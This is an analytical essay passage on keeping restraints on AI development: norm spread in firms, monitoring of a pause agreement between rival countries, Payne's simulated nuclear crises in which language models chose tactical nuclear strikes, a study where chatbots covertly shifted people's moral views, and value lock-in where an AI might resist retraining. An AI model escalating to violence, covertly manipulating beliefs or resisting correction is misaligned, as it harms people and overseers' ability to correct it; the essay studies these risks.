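If new employees take two years to absorb a norm and a company's staff doubles every year, only a quarter of the staff will have absorbed it at any time. If the staff doubles every four years, 71 per cent will have. A fast-growing company could compensate by hiring people who already hold the norm, as Kennedy did when he appointed McNamara and Rusk, but only if enough of them are available.

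Stigma from outside could also weaken the norm inside a company by driving out researchers who hold it. If 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers hold the norm and 300 of them resign in protest, the share who hold it falls from 40 per cent to 14 per cent (100 of the remaining 700). The resignations would slow the company, perhaps a good deal, but leave it less restrained. Campaigners who want both a stigma and a responsible profession therefore have to decide whether they want scrupulous researchers to leave or stay.

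Directors or investors could still overrule the researchers who stay, as politicians overruled American interrogators on torture. Researchers have more bargaining power than interrogators because they are hard to replace. They would lose much of that power once AI could do their work, which is when a restraint on recursive self-improvement would matter most.

The number of developers matters too, because a single breach could be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that each developer has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the restraint in any year, whatever the others do. With *n* developers, the chance that nobody breaks it for *y* years is

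0.98<sup>*ny*</sup>

Suppose each AI developer has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a restraint in any year, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that none breaks it is 74 per cent over three years and 36 per cent over ten. With fifty, it is 36 per cent after one year. Real developers watch one another, so one breach would probably make the next more likely. A norm among a few companies could provide some years of safety, and more if governments kept the number of developers small.

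### Enforcement while a habit forms

Governments might use inspections to hold everyone to a pause on AI development until keeping to it became a habit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study how long two rival countries would keep such an agreement voluntarily. The paper is partly a response to the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to pause development in 2035 and resume in 2040.

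In his main example, one country is six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI but go on installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower cheats, it advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader already knows. Let *G* be the gap between them, *δ* the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *a* its monthly progress from its own research. In the simplest version of the model, where *a* stays constant once the cheating starts, the follower draws level after

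(1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. The gap stays the same for as long as both countries comply. But the follower's capacity for research doubles every year as its computing power grows, so the later it starts to cheat, the larger *a* is and the sooner it catches up. In Gan's full model, catching up takes 12 months at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. This is the time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond, and Gan calls it the response window.

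He then works out how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being found out in time gets 3.2. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month and the window is *w* months, a cheat escapes with probability *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

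2.5 ≥ 3.2*e*<sup>−*mw*</sup> + 1.0(1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>)

*m* must therefore be at least 0.383/*w*, so monitoring has to double whenever the window halves. Each country loses 27*m* to monitoring. Once that loss exceeds the 1.5 it gains by not racing, it would rather race.

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
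| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff from the agreement falls to 1.0, the value of racing, at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would be better off racing. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. If a country needed two months to restart its own programme after discovering that the other had cheated, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. A verified promise that both countries would do the same safety research would extend the limit to month 25.5.

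Evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and if monitoring were at its original cost, the agreement could not begin.

Gan chose these numbers for illustration, not as estimates. At the start, the minimum monitoring needed to deter a calculating government would catch only 32 per cent of cheating in time. When he replaces his assumed dangers with the much higher ones in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that neither country would believe the other's threat to restart. But he leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement, which could make cooperation easier.

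These limits are all shorter than the five-year pause, and far shorter than the 15 years that passed before the campaign to make nuclear weapons ordinary failed. Gan also gives a formula for the response window between two countries with equal AI and equal computing power. If a 12-month lead would be decisive, the window starts at 12 months and shrinks to about 16 days after five years. After 15 years it would be 23 minutes, but that assumes computing power has grown a billionfold, which is hardly realistic. The window shrinks in the model only because computing power grows, so an agreement meant to last for decades would probably have to limit the number of chips as well as how countries use them.

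The countries in the model never form a habit of restraint, but one can be added. If by month 18 officials had come to value a successful breakout at 2.8 instead of 3.2, perhaps because they would be ashamed of it, the shortest window that could support the agreement would fall from 6.9 months to 3.3. The agreement could then last until month 31.8, where Gan's example ends. If cheating no longer looked better than complying, the countries would need no monitoring. Enforcement could therefore sustain the agreement until restraint was taken for granted, provided that habit reduced the temptation to cheat faster than new chips shortened the window.

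Nobody has measured how quickly inspections lead people to take a restraint for granted. Inspections might even delay this, because inspectors and the officials who supervise them have to keep imagining how each side could cheat.

### AI models as carriers of the norm

Developers replace their AI models within months, and each new model gets its norms from training. If AI does much of the work of AI research, a model that refused to take part in unsupervised self-improvement could help keep the restraint whatever its users believed, rather like the electronic locks that Kennedy's government fitted to nuclear weapons. But its developer could train the refusal out of the next model, so the people in charge would still need a reason to leave it in.

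An experiment with simulated nuclear crises suggests that models do not simply inherit human restraints. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

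At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear weapons as tools, with no sign of horror. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 to that level the other two times.

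A restraint can depend heavily on circumstances. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline but in every game with one. Payne suspects that its training rewarded cautious answers and gave it a high threshold for violence instead of an absolute prohibition, though he cannot prove this without access to the training details. The American ban on torture also seemed firm until officials felt time was running out.

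The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of how an AI would behave in a real crisis. The games could be won or lost, but no one was hurt in them, and in some scenarios a model was told that its opportunity might not come again. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the counts include moves that accidents made more extreme. Payne did not have people play under the same rules for comparison, though he cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But as in the surveys of Americans, part of the result may come from putting nuclear weapons on the list of options.

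Payne's games show that training on human writing is not enough to give a model the nuclear taboo, even though that writing must include many condemnations of nuclear war. Developers who want a model to observe a restraint will have to teach it deliberately and test whether the model keeps to it under pressure, including deadlines. The three models in the games came from three companies and behaved quite differently, so one careful developer would not be enough.

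AI models could also change what people believe. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting effects from five-minute conversations about an immoral event. The chatbot was instructed to raise a person's moral rating of the event if it was below the middle of a nine-point scale and lower it if it was above, without revealing which way it was pushing. If this also works for views about weapons or AI, chatbots that talk to millions of people could spread a norm in much less than a generation. They could also weaken one just as fast, depending on what the people who write their instructions choose.

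### Freezing one generation's values

The opposite worry is that AI could stop norms from changing. If governments, schools and companies come to rely on systems that keep the same values indefinitely, the views of the people who trained those systems could last for centuries after those people die. Philosophers call this value lock-in. An AI that nobody replaces would be like a member of Ryder's stagnant society of immortals. If governments in 1780 had relied on an AI trained on the respectable opinion of the time, it would have treated the slave trade as normal and might still have been advising them to keep the trade a century later.

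Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. One of Payne's possible explanations for the models' behaviour is that they learned from Cold War writing on strategy, much of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. If he is right, the models learned the attitudes of a period when the taboo was still forming, and most of the people who held them are now dead.

Lock-in is unlikely for now, because developers replace models often and can correct a model's values in the next version. The danger would be greater if an AI could resist retraining, or if a government made one set of values compulsory and used AI to enforce it.

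Lock-in would make any flaws in a restraint on dangerous AI permanent along with the restraint itself, which some people might welcome. If developers had built OpenAI's perplexity limit permanently into their systems in November 2026, they would have kept the flaws that Kaplan pointed out a few days later.
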